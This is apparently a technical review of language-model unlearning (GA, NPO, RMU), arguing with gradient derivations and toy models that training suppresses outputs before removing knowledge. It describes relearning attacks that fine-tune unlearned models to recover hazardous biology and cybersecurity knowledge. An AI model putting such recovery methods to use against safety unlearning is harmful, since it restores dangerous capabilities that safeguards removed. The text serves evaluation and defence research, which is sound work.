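# Gradient geometry and simplicity bias in language model unlearning: why output suppression tends to come first

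## Unlearning objectives and the claim about which solution comes first

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. For large language models, that data may be private records, copyrighted books or instructions that would help someone build a weapon. Part of the demand is legal. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, cites Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets individuals request the erasure of their personal data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 180 papers published since 2021.

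Studies of unlearning often find that a model stops producing the text, but a little further training brings it back, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Gradient descent changes a model's parameters in small steps that each lower the loss. A possible explanation is that it reaches settings that block the output well before it reaches any that lack the knowledge.

### From hidden states to next-token probabilities

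A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens so far, and training raises the probability of the tokens that actually follow. Nearly all current models use the transformer architecture, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present as a series of additions. Each position in the text carries a vector, the hidden state $h$. Layer $\ell$ adds two vectors to it, one from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and one from a feed-forward block, which works on that position alone:

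$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

After the last layer $L$, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the hidden state into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$z = W_U h_L, \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Real models also normalise $h_L$ before this step. Since the final hidden state is a sum and $W_U$ acts linearly, each logit is also a sum, with one term for every block. Training can therefore lower a token's logit by weakening the blocks that supplied the fact, which changes the stored fact. It can also leave the stored fact unchanged and lower the logit by adding a vector in a later layer that cancels those blocks' contribution, or by altering the token's row of $W_U$.

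Some evidence suggests that content and its final expression occupy different layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a separate readout for every layer of eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the earliest layers, the readout ranked the model's eventual token first at roughly 20% of positions, while applying $W_U$ directly to the same hidden states revealed almost nothing. Roughly the last fifth of the layers converted the winning token into a form that $W_U$ could decode. The study concerned ordinary text, not unlearned facts, but it makes it easy to imagine late layers blocking knowledge that is present in early ones.

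### Four losses for forgetting

Unlearning starts from an original model and two datasets. The forget set $D_f$ contains the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set $D_r$ contains data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Researchers usually judge success by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained model, which is trained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large model is too expensive, so experimenters use small or fictitious forget sets, or skip the comparison. Below, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$.

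Gradient ascent (GA) is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so that minimising it pushes the log-probability of forget-set text down:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The gradient ascent (GA) loss has no lower bound. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show that for a simple softmax classifier, the gradient on the correct answer's weights is $(1-p)\,x$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer and $x$ is the input. The gradient is small while the model is confident in the answer and approaches its full size as $p$ falls to zero. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, the models they trained with GA soon produced gibberish and lost their general abilities, which the paper calls catastrophic collapse.

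Gradient difference adds a brake, in the form of ordinary training on the retain set with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = L_{\text{GA}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for the collapse, treats forget-set text as dispreferred relative to the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

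$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The NPO gradient is the GA gradient with each example multiplied by a weight $W = 2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$. The weight is 1 at the start, so the two methods begin in the same direction. It shrinks as the example's probability falls, at a rate that depends on $\beta$. After a hundredfold drop in probability, the weight is about 0.02 at $\beta=1$ but still 0.77 at $\beta=0.1$. As $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO approaches GA.

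Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on hidden states and leaves the output probabilities out of the loss. It drives the layer-$\ell$ hidden state of forget-set text towards a fixed target $c\,u$, where $u$ is a random vector of length 1 and the number $c$ sets the length of the target, and it holds the hidden states of retain-set text where they were:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left\|h_\theta^{(\ell)}(x)-c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left\|h_\theta^{(\ell)}(x)-h_{\text{ref}}^{(\ell)}(x)\right\|^2$$

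The method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. A forerunner of RMU, which built its target vector from prompts about novices and experts, cut the biology score of the model Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by 1.5 points, so the unlearning was close to a complete success judged by outputs alone.

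### Telling suppression from removal

Ren and colleagues classify methods by their intended effect. GA, gradient difference and NPO are intended to remove knowledge, and RMU is intended to suppress it. This classification does not predict results well, as they argue. In an experiment they describe, after GA-type unlearning, the hidden states of forget-set questions were far from those of both retain-set questions and questions the model had never seen, although all three came from the same synthetic source. A retrained model would have no basis for distinguishing the forget-set questions from the unseen ones, but the unlearned model still distinguished them and used the distinction to withhold the answer.

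Suppression and removal can be defined by testing whether the knowledge is recoverable. Suppression, or an output-blocking solution, is a parameter setting that gives a good forget loss but leaves the knowledge recoverable from the model. Removal is a change after which the knowledge is no easier to recover than from a model never trained on it. Unlearning can also simply damage the model. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing methods tend either to leave knowledge that can be revived by emphasizing a keyword or to disrupt the model across all prompts. Because a damaged model may also pass a recovery test, any claim of removal also requires checking that the model has kept its other abilities.

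Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly as zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer. For example, if unlearning has removed the year the World Health Organization was founded, the final weights should not differ predictably from what they would have been had it been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. Nobody can compute this mutual information for a real model, so they estimated it with a relearning attack, in which they briefly fine-tuned the model to try to recover the knowledge.

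For the attack, the researchers collected facts that could not be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them at random into a large part T and a small part V. They unlearned both parts, fine-tuned the unlearned model on T alone, and measured its accuracy on V. Since T carries no information about V, fine-tuning cannot teach the model the V facts and can only undo whatever was suppressing them.

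On Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V, the attacked models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. This held for gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, on facts learned in pretraining, at settings that lowered retain accuracy by no more than 5%. Loosening the retain constraint did not help much. In one series, stronger unlearning with RMU lowered retain accuracy to 25%, but fine-tuning on T still restored high accuracy on V.

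They also checked the test on a case where the information was known to remain in the weights. They taught a model random names and birthdays while training only the first half of its layers, then froze that half and ran gradient difference on the second half, so unlearning could not change the layers that held the birthdays. Forget accuracy was 35% after unlearning and returned to 83% after the attack.

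Another experiment with birthdays, in which the whole model was fine-tuned on them before unlearning, gave a different result for two of the methods. After gradient difference and wrong-answer training, less than 35% could be recovered, which is not far above guessing on four-way questions. After RMU, most of it could still be recovered. An early version of the paper reported recovery for the other two methods as well, but this was caused by duplicate names in the dataset and was later corrected. The test can therefore indicate something close to removal, though a low score on V is weaker evidence than a high one. If a model hid each fact by a separate mechanism, fine-tuning on T might not affect the mechanisms for V.

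The 88% figure applies to methods from 2024. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran the same split test on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 57.6% on cybersecurity questions before unlearning. RMU lowered the score to 28.7%, and the attack raised it back to 54.6%. When they used a newer combination of methods that restricts which directions unlearning may use, the attack raised the score only from 25.9% to 31.6%, with MMLU almost unchanged. This is a large improvement against one attack. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on held-out biology questions and found that none prevented relearning once the attacker tried enough learning rates. Some questions in that benchmark share facts, so part of the recovery may have been new learning.

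Attacks that fine-tune on the forget set are even harder to interpret. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with NPO went from 26% to 51% on biology questions after three epochs of relearning, and to 63% when the attacker had 60 samples. Some of this could be new learning, though 60 samples is not many for so large a gain. Attacking a retrained model in the same way gives a baseline for new learning. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) includes this baseline and shows how much the choice of attack matters. No unlearned model recovered anything when the attacker's optimizer was plain stochastic gradient descent, so a test with only that optimizer would have passed every method.

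### The argument in four premises

The explanation from gradient descent runs as follows.

1. Many parameter settings lower the forget loss, and they include both output-blocking settings and settings that lack the knowledge.
2. The output-blocking ones lie along steeper directions from the original model, or nearer to it.
3. Gradient descent goes to steep or near solutions first.
4. Once it has arrived, little pressure towards removal remains.

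Therefore suppression comes first, and usually last.

An invented example with two directions in parameter space illustrates the premises. Moving a distance $b$ along one direction adds blocking and lowers the forget-set logit by $3b$. Moving a distance $r$ along the other erodes the stored fact and lowers the logit by $r$. The loss is satisfied when the logit has fallen by 10. Gradient descent moves along each direction in proportion to its slope, three units of blocking for every unit of erosion, and stops at $b=3$, $r=1$. Removing the fact without any blocking would have taken $r=10$, so the model satisfies the loss with a tenth of that removal. In this example the steeper route also leads to the nearest solution. In a deep network it may not, because a direction can start steep and flatten out long before the loss is low. Premise 2 therefore contains two separate claims.

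High recovery after an attack supports the conclusion but does not by itself support any of the premises, since other explanations predict the same recovery. Each premise could be false even if the others are true.

Premise 1 fails if the loss penalises blocking. Deeb and Roger propose such an objective, which is to choose the unlearning method that minimises accuracy on V after the attacker's best attempt. An output-blocking setting scores badly on it. Premise 1 also fails if fine-tuning cannot reach any setting that lacks the knowledge. Ren and colleagues note that no theory guarantees that GA-type methods can truly remove data from a language model. If they cannot, fine-tuning would end in suppression because no other solution was reachable, and steepness would not be needed to explain the result.

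The birthday result bears on premise 2. In that experiment, gradient difference lowered the same kind of loss as in the others and came close to removing the knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, in which case removal may have been about as easy to reach as blocking. If that is right, the order of solutions depends on how the model acquired the knowledge, and finding where blocking has the advantage requires layer-by-layer gradients and measured weight changes.

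Premise 3 depends on the optimizer, because steepness is defined per unit of step length, and the measure of step length differs between optimizers. In the invented example, an optimizer that moved equally far along both directions would stop at $b=r=2.5$, with a quarter of the removal instead of a tenth. Large steps could also carry the model past the nearest solution.

Premise 4 applies differently to the four losses. NPO's gradient fades as the text becomes improbable, and the forget term of RMU has no gradient once the hidden state reaches its target. GA keeps lowering the probability of the same text, however low it already is, but more blocking can achieve this just as well as less knowledge can. Deeb and Roger often recovered the facts even from models they had unlearned with no retain loss.

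## Steepest descent on a forget loss, layer by layer

Premise 2 is partly a claim about slopes at the original model. The form of those slopes can be derived by applying the chain rule backward through the network, starting at the logits.

### The error at the logits

Take one position in a forget-set text, where the correct next token is $y$. The GA loss for that position is the token's log-probability, which under the softmax equals $z_y - \log\sum_v e^{z_v}$. Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

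$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1-p(y) & \text{if } v = y\\ -p(v) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In vector form this is $e_y - p$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. We call this vector the logit error. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of it, which lowers the correct token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. Ordinary training on the same text has the same error with the opposite sign.

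Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and the model has memorised A. With logits of 5.3, 0 and 0, the probabilities are 0.990, 0.005 and 0.005. The error is (0.010, −0.005, −0.005), so the gradient is close to zero. Once the probability of A has fallen to 0.10, with B and C at 0.45 each, the error is (0.90, −0.45, −0.45), which is 90 times as large.

Yang (2025) objects to GA on these grounds in *CE-U*. The objection also applies to NPO, which starts out identical to GA. Yang instead proposes a loss that trains the model towards its own output distribution with the correct token removed. The gradient of this loss on the correct logit is $p(y)$, so it starts large and fades.

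*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) writes the same GA gradient as $\frac{1}{p}\nabla p$ and attributes the damage GA does to the factor $1/p$. But $\nabla p$ itself contains a factor of $p$, which cancels the $1/p$, so the logit error stays bounded as $p$ goes to zero, with length at most $\sqrt 2$. Any growth beyond that comes from the hidden states and weights that multiply the error during backpropagation.

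Their measurements are consistent with a slow start followed by a surge. They ran GA on Llama-2-7B for about 60 steps and tracked the dot product between the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the model's ordinary loss on the forget set. For GA, this dot product is minus the squared length of the gradient. It went from near zero to about −350,000, which corresponds to a gradient length of roughly 590, with the most extreme values between steps 20 and 40. The error does not fade once the token is improbable. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) prove in *Stable Forgetting* that continued ascent can make the logits grow without limit, along with the last layer's weights or gradients.

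The slow start also means that the early steps may mostly affect wording that the model never memorised. A text's gradient is a sum over its positions. If the model gives 19 tokens in a text probability 0.99 and one token probability 0.5, the errors on the correct logits total 0.19 for the 19 memorised tokens and 0.5 for the uncertain one.

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlearners Can Lie* that training can lower the correct token's probability either by lowering its logit or by raising the logits of unrelated tokens. The error does both, and it raises the logits of more probable alternatives by more. If B is slightly more probable than C, B's lead therefore grows with each step. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the first answer token on hazardous biology questions. After GA-type unlearning, a few tokens had very high logits and the rest were far behind.

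Many of those tokens were rare or irrelevant to the question, whereas the calculation for a single position would lead us to expect the most plausible wrong answer. Sharing weights across prompts may explain the difference. These models were also badly damaged. The number of general-knowledge questions they answered correctly fell from 1,591 to 53 after both gradient difference and NPO.

### From the logits to the weights

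Since $z = W_U h$, the chain rule turns the logit error into two further gradients, one for the unembedding matrix and one for the final hidden state:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_U} = (e_y - p)\,h^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = W_U^\top (e_y - p) = w_y - \sum_v p(v)\, w_v$$

Here $w_v$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $v$. The gradient for the unembedding matrix has rank one, so every row is a multiple of $h$. The gradient for the hidden state is the correct token's row of $W_U$ minus the probability-weighted average of all rows of $W_U$. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) derive both gradients for ordinary training in *Backward Lens* and show that the gradient of any weight matrix has rank at most the number of tokens in the text.

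To continue the example, let the hidden state be $h = (2, 1)$ and let the rows be $w_A = (2.4, 0.5)$, $w_B = (-1, 2)$ and $w_C = (1, -2)$. These produce the logits 5.3, 0 and 0. At the memorised starting point the two gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_U} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.020 & 0.010\\ -0.010 & -0.005\\ -0.010 & -0.005\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (0.024,\ 0.005)$$

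A step of size 1 on the unembedding matrix lowers A's logit by 0.050, which is the error of 0.01 times the squared length of $h$, 5. The same step on the hidden state lowers it by 0.060, which is 0.01 times the squared length of $w_A$, about 6. In general the other rows also contribute to the second figure, but here they cancel. Which route is steeper depends on whether the hidden state or the token's row is longer.

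In a real model, normalisation has a large effect on this comparison. A hidden state with 4,096 entries and a root-mean-square size of 1 has length 64 and squared length 4,096. The token's row would also need length 64 for the two routes to be equally steep. This gives some support to premise 2 for the last matrix, though learned scaling factors change the numbers and each model would need its own measurement.

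The hidden state is not a parameter, so any change to it has to come from weights in earlier layers. The final hidden state is a sum of the outputs of all the blocks, so the gradient $W_U^\top(e_y - p)$ reaches every block directly, as Katz and colleagues point out for the feed-forward blocks. Earlier blocks also receive indirect terms through the later blocks that take their output as input. The gradient therefore does not necessarily weaken before it reaches the layers that store a fact, even if many layers lie in between.

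What the gradient does inside a feed-forward block matters more for the question of removal. Such a block has two matrices. The first decides how strongly each of its neurons activates, and the second holds an output vector for each neuron, which the block adds to the hidden state in proportion to the activation. Write $m_j$ for the activation of neuron $j$, $v_j$ for its output vector and $\delta$ for the gradient arriving from above. The equations in *Backward Lens* then give

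$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = m_j\,\delta$$

This gradient does not depend on what $v_j$ currently contains. Suppose one neuron supplies the memorised token and has an activation of 1, while another is unrelated to the token but has an activation of 3. A gradient step subtracts three times as much of $\delta$ from the unrelated neuron's output vector. The neuron's activation multiplies this change again in the output, so the unrelated neuron accounts for nine tenths of the drop in the logit, by adding a new vector that cancels the fact.

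In the first matrix, by contrast, the gradient for neuron $j$ is proportional to $v_j \cdot \delta$, so training lowers the activation of neurons whose output vectors promote the token and raises the activation of those that oppose it. This singles out the neurons that supply the fact, but it leaves their output vectors unchanged, so something that reactivates the neurons could bring the fact back. These are first-order effects of one step on one prompt, but they apply at every depth, so they give a more specific reason to expect blocking than a layer's position does.

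All of this holds for any loss that depends on the weights only through the logits, including NPO and Yang's loss, if we replace $e_y - p$ with that loss's logit gradient.

The unembedding matrix clearly differs from the layers before it in one respect. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden state, so $W_U^\top$ discards part of the error. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured this loss in five model families on ordinary web text. They found that 95% to 99% of the logit gradient's norm lay in directions that cannot pass back to the hidden state. The component that does pass back is orthogonal to the discarded one, so it still has about 14% to 31% of the original norm, which agrees with the cosine similarity of 0.1 to 0.3 that they report.

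The three-token example has a small version of the same problem. Gradient descent should raise the logits of B and C together, but their rows in the unembedding matrix point in opposite directions, so any change to the hidden state that raises one logit lowers the other. Only a change to the matrix itself can raise both.

Godey and Artzi consider the discarded part of the error lost to training. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, replies that this part still trains the unembedding matrix, whose gradient $(e_y - p)h^\top$ uses the whole error. In a small four-layer model, removing this part from the matrix's updates raised the validation loss from 2.26 to 2.89, while halving the number of directions passed back to the hidden state raised it by only 0.06.

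For unlearning, some of the change that the loss specifies can therefore happen only in the last matrix. It is unclear how much this favours blocking, because the discarded part mostly concerns how probability is spread over thousands of other tokens, and the term that matters most for forgetting, the correct token's own row, still passes back to earlier layers.

### Steepest in which norm

Which direction is steepest depends on the measure of step length. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, define steepest descent as the step $\Delta w$ that minimises

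$$g^\top \Delta w + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\Delta w\|^2$$

where $g$ is the gradient, $\lambda$ is a number that controls the size of the step, and $\|\cdot\|$ is a norm chosen in advance. Changing the norm changes the direction of the answer as well as its length.

With the Euclidean norm, the square root of the summed squares, the steepest descent step is a multiple of $-g$, which is plain gradient descent. If the norm is instead the step's largest entry in absolute value, shrinking the other entries does not reduce the norm. All entries therefore move by the same amount, and the step is a multiple of $-\text{sign}(g)$, which is called sign descent. Adam, the optimizer behind most language model training, reduces to sign descent without its running averages. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply this analysis to forget losses in *Spectral Unlearning* and note that most unlearning uses AdamW,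 a version of Adam with weight decay.

The third norm, the spectral norm, treats each weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a size called its singular value. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. For a gradient matrix $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, with the singular values in $\Sigma$, the steepest descent step under this norm is a multiple of $-UV^\top$, which keeps the directions and sets all the singular values to 1. The Muon optimizer approximates this step.

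If a gradient matrix has singular values 10 and 1, the Euclidean step moves ten times as far along the first direction as along the second. Each direction lowers the loss by its slope times the distance moved, so the first accounts for 100/101 of the improvement. The spectral step moves equally far along both, so the first accounts for 10/11.

Muon only approximates this ideal. It averages the gradient over recent steps, scales the average to length 1, and then repeats an operation that takes little compute and moves every singular value $s$ to $\frac{3}{2}s - \frac{1}{2}s^3$. In the form Choi and colleagues give, the scaling and five rounds of this operation turn singular values of 10 and 1 into 1.00 and 0.66.

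Sign descent equalises entries, and this may or may not equalise directions. Two matrices with the singular values 10 and 1 show the difference:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 5.5 & 4.5\\ 4.5 & 5.5\end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the first case, the signs move both directions equally. In the second, they form a rank-one matrix, and the weaker direction does not move at all. Adam therefore does not necessarily spread an unlearning update over more directions than gradient descent does.

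Suppose the gradient entries in a late layer are 100 times as large as those in an early one. Gradient descent moves the late weights 100 times as far, while sign descent moves every weight in both layers by the same amount. Larger gradients in a layer therefore do not by themselves mean that its weights move more. Wang and colleagues report large gradients in shallow layers for GA, but this alone does not show that those layers change most.

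Steepness still matters under sign descent, but less than under gradient descent. Each late-layer weight contributes 100 times as much to the fall in the loss as each early-layer weight. Under gradient descent the factor would be 10,000, because the slope determines both how far a weight moves and how much each unit of movement lowers the loss. The same rule explains why, in the earlier invented example with slopes of 3 and 1, blocking provided nine tenths of the fall in the logit under gradient descent and three quarters under equal movement.

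Sign descent also avoids the slow start. An error of 0.01 has the same sign as an error of 0.9, so the first step on a memorised token is as large as any other. Adam behaves much the same way because it divides each gradient by its own recent size. Yang's complaint about vanishing gradients therefore applies less to most unlearning runs than to plain gradient descent. Adding a retain loss brings the problem back somewhat, because the optimizer then takes the sign of the combined gradient, and a small forget gradient can have little effect on entries where the retain gradient is larger.

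Treating Adam as sign descent ignores its averages, which is a significant gap. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) points out that practitioners never run Adam without them, and that theory does not yet explain what they do to the geometry. With averaging, an entry whose gradient keeps the same sign from batch to batch moves at close to full speed, while one whose gradient keeps flipping sign moves much less. Layers with more consistent gradients would then change more, whatever the size of those gradients. The spectral description of Muon is also incomplete in practice, because Muon typically updates only some of the weights. Choi and colleagues, for example, use spectral updates for the attention and feed-forward matrices but AdamW for the embedding layers.

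### A model with two weights

We can use the smallest network with an early and a late layer to test the claim that output layers are steeper. Let the output be $f = ab$, where the early weight $b$ stores the fact and the output weight $a$ expresses it. Unlearning lowers $f$ to zero, either by blocking, where $a$ goes to zero and the fact stays in $b$ but the model fails to express it, or by removal, where $b$ goes to zero and the fact is gone.

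Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With $f$ itself as the loss, it moves the weights according to

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -a$$

Each weight moves at a speed equal to the magnitude of the other. The time derivative of $a^2 - b^2$ is $-2ab + 2ab = 0$, so this difference stays constant. It also stays constant for any other loss that depends only on $ab$.

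If the weights start at $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, the difference $a^2 - b^2$ is −15, so $f$ can reach zero only at $a = 0$ and $b = \sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$. The early weight $b$ has then shrunk by about 3%, so this is almost pure blocking. If the weights start at $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, the initial output is still 4, but the early weight reaches zero and the output weight falls only to about 3.87, which is removal. In both cases, the smaller weight reaches zero because it moves faster and has less far to go, regardless of which layer it is in.

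In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) solve a slightly larger version, $f = a\,w^\top x$, for ordinary learning. They call an initialization with a large output weight "upstream", because the earlier layer then learns faster, and they call the reverse "downstream". They also allow each layer its own learning rate. In the notation used here, the quantity that stays constant is then $\eta_b a^2 - \eta_a b^2$. Starting from $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, the early weight would reach zero first only if its learning rate were more than 16 times that of the output weight.

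The optimizer changes how much of the early weight survives. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, show that under sign descent the constant quantity is $|a| - |b|$. Both weights then shrink at the same speed, with these results:

| Start | Gradient flow, when $f = 0$ | Sign descent, when $f = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 1,\ b = 4$ | $a = 0,\ b = 3.87$ | $a = 0,\ b = 3$ |
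| $a = 4,\ b = 1$ | $a = 3.87,\ b = 0$ | $a = 3,\ b = 0$ |
| $a = 2,\ b = 2$ | both approach 0 but never reach it | both reach 0 |

Sign descent does not reverse the order in either unequal case, but from the blocking start it reduces the early weight by a quarter instead of 3%.

For layers that start with equal strength, *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (Sabanayagam and Lucey, 2026) gives results for products of whole matrices trained with a squared loss. Some components have a correct size of zero, so each resembles a fact that training should remove. Sign descent and an idealised Muon drive such a component to zero in finite time, while gradient descent slows down as the component shrinks. With two layers and a starting output of 4, gradient flow leaves $4/(1+8t)$ after time $t$, or about 0.05 at $t = 10$. The results also assume that the directions within the layers line up, and one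 should not expect these conditions in a trained language model.

Other assumptions matter less. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) notes that finite steps break exact conservation, but in this example each step multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by $1 - \eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size. A step size of 0.1, far larger than is usual for language models, changes it by 1% per step. The rule for sign descent is less secure, since Jacobs and colleagues note that it has no general counterpart for products of matrices.

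A more important simplification is that the model stores only one fact. Suppose instead that one output weight $a$ serves many facts, each with its own early weight $b_i$, so that $f_i = a b_i$ and the loss is the sum of all the $f_i$. The constant quantity is now $a^2 - \sum_i b_i^2$. A single fact with $a = 4$ and $b = 1$ was removed. With 100 such facts, the constant is $16 - 100 = -84$, so the output weight reaches zero while every $b_i$ remains at about 0.92. The output weight reaches zero first because all the facts contribute to its gradient, while only one fact contributes to the gradient of each $b_i$. A retain loss would resist this change if the output weight also served facts outside the forget set.

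In this version, Deeb and Roger's split test would distinguish blocking from removal. After blocking, retraining on some of the facts restores $a$, which brings back the other facts too. After removal, the same retraining leaves the other facts' early weights at zero, so they do not return. With only one fact, an attack could not distinguish the two outcomes, because restoring the output to 4 requires moving one weight from 0 to 1.03 in either case.

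The preference for blocking comes from the relative sizes of the weights and from how many facts share them, not from depth alone. Neither the sizes nor the sharing is known in advance for a given model. Large forget sets plausibly tend to favour blocking because more facts share the same output weights. A forget set of a few unrelated facts could behave quite differently.

A layer's depth alone also doesn't determine whether changing it removes knowledge or blocks its output. The RMU loss has no gradient in the layers above $\ell$ or in the unembedding matrix. Yet the birthdays that Deeb and Roger fine-tuned into the model survived RMU much better than they survived gradient difference, which could change the output layers.

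## Measurements of where unlearning changes the network

If a layer's depth does not decide whether changing it blocks a fact or removes it, the claim that unlearning acts mainly at the output end of a network needs evidence from trained models. Researchers have measured four quantities that are easy to confuse:

- Gradient size is the length of the forget loss's gradient for a layer's weights, which gives the slope at one moment of training.
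- Weight change is how far training actually moved those weights. It also depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the retain loss.
- Activation change is how much the hidden states after a layer differ between the original and the unlearned model on the same input.
- Recoverable knowledge is how well a classifier, or another model, can obtain the answer from the hidden state after a layer.

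These measurements can point to different layers in the same network. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. One carries general content and stays at 5. The other carries a fact, and an early weight $b = 1$ sets its value. A later layer multiplies the fact's coordinate by 10 and adds a late weight $c$, which starts at 0, so the output is $f = 10b + c = 10$. The gradient of $f$ is 10 for $b$ and 1 for $c$. When gradient descent has lowered $f$ to zero, $b$ has fallen from 1 to about 0.01 and $c$ from 0 to about −0.10. The change in the early weight accounts for 99% of the fall in $f$ and removes almost all of the fact from the hidden state.

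Someone who compared only the activations would conclude the opposite, that unlearning had acted late. After the early layer, the hidden state has moved from (5, 1) to (5, 0.01), and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. After the late layer, the hidden state has moved from (5, 10) to (5, 0), and the cosine similarity is 0.45.

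Transformers can produce this pattern without amplification, because their hidden states are running sums of layer outputs. If unlearning adds the same small vector to the output of each of 32 layers, the hidden state differs from the original by one copy of that vector after the first layer and by 32 copies after the last, although every layer changed equally. If the added vectors are the same size but point in unrelated directions, the final difference is still about 5.7 times as large as the first.

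The amount of knowledge that can still be recovered from a network is the measurement closest to the definition of removal. But it means little unless it is compared with the amount recoverable from a model retrained without the data, because a network can often infer something about data it has never seen.

### Forgetting a class in an image classifier

The fullest set of these measurements in a single network comes from Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They used ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier with an input layer, four groups of layers numbered 1 to 4, and a classifier head. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They then made it forget one class by training it to give random wrong labels to that class and correct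 labels to the others. They did this for ten classes in each dataset, with three random seeds per class.

The researchers tested SalUn, an unlearning method that updates only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. They compared its mask, which here let half of the weights train, with a random mask of the same size and with no mask. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero in all three cases.

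To find out what remained, they ran a prototype test on the features, the activations just before the head. They averaged the features of five images from the forgotten class and counted how many other images of that class lay closer to this average than to the averages of other classes. On CIFAR-10 the test recovered 93.2% of the images with SalUn's mask, 93.9% with the random mask and 93.6% with no mask. The original model scored 94.3%, a retrained model 41.5% and an untrained network 25.5%. Unlearning had left the class almost as recoverable as before, and the choice of weights made little difference.

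Habbati and colleagues explain this by where the gradient is concentrated. Before unlearning began, layer groups 3 and 4 and the head together held about 92% of the squared length of the forget gradient on CIFAR-10 and about 81% on CIFAR-100, so any mask they tried would leave most of the update in those layers. The gradient on the retained classes had 95% and 79% of its squared length in the same layers, so the pattern is not specific to forgetting. SalUn's masks were not very specific either, since the mask for one class overlapped with the masks for other classes about as much as with a mask computed from the retain set.

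These percentages show that the steepest direction lies mostly in the late layers, but largely because most of the weights are there. Later layers of a ResNet-18 have more channels, and groups 3 and 4 and the head contain about 94% of all its weights. On CIFAR-10, the average weight in this late region has a slightly smaller squared gradient than the average weight in the earliest layers. On CIFAR-100, the average squared gradient in the earliest layers is between three and four times that of the late region. The gradient of the random-label loss, which drove the actual training, was more concentrated in the late region, with 99% there on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CIFAR-100. The first figure is above the region's share of the weights and the second is below it.

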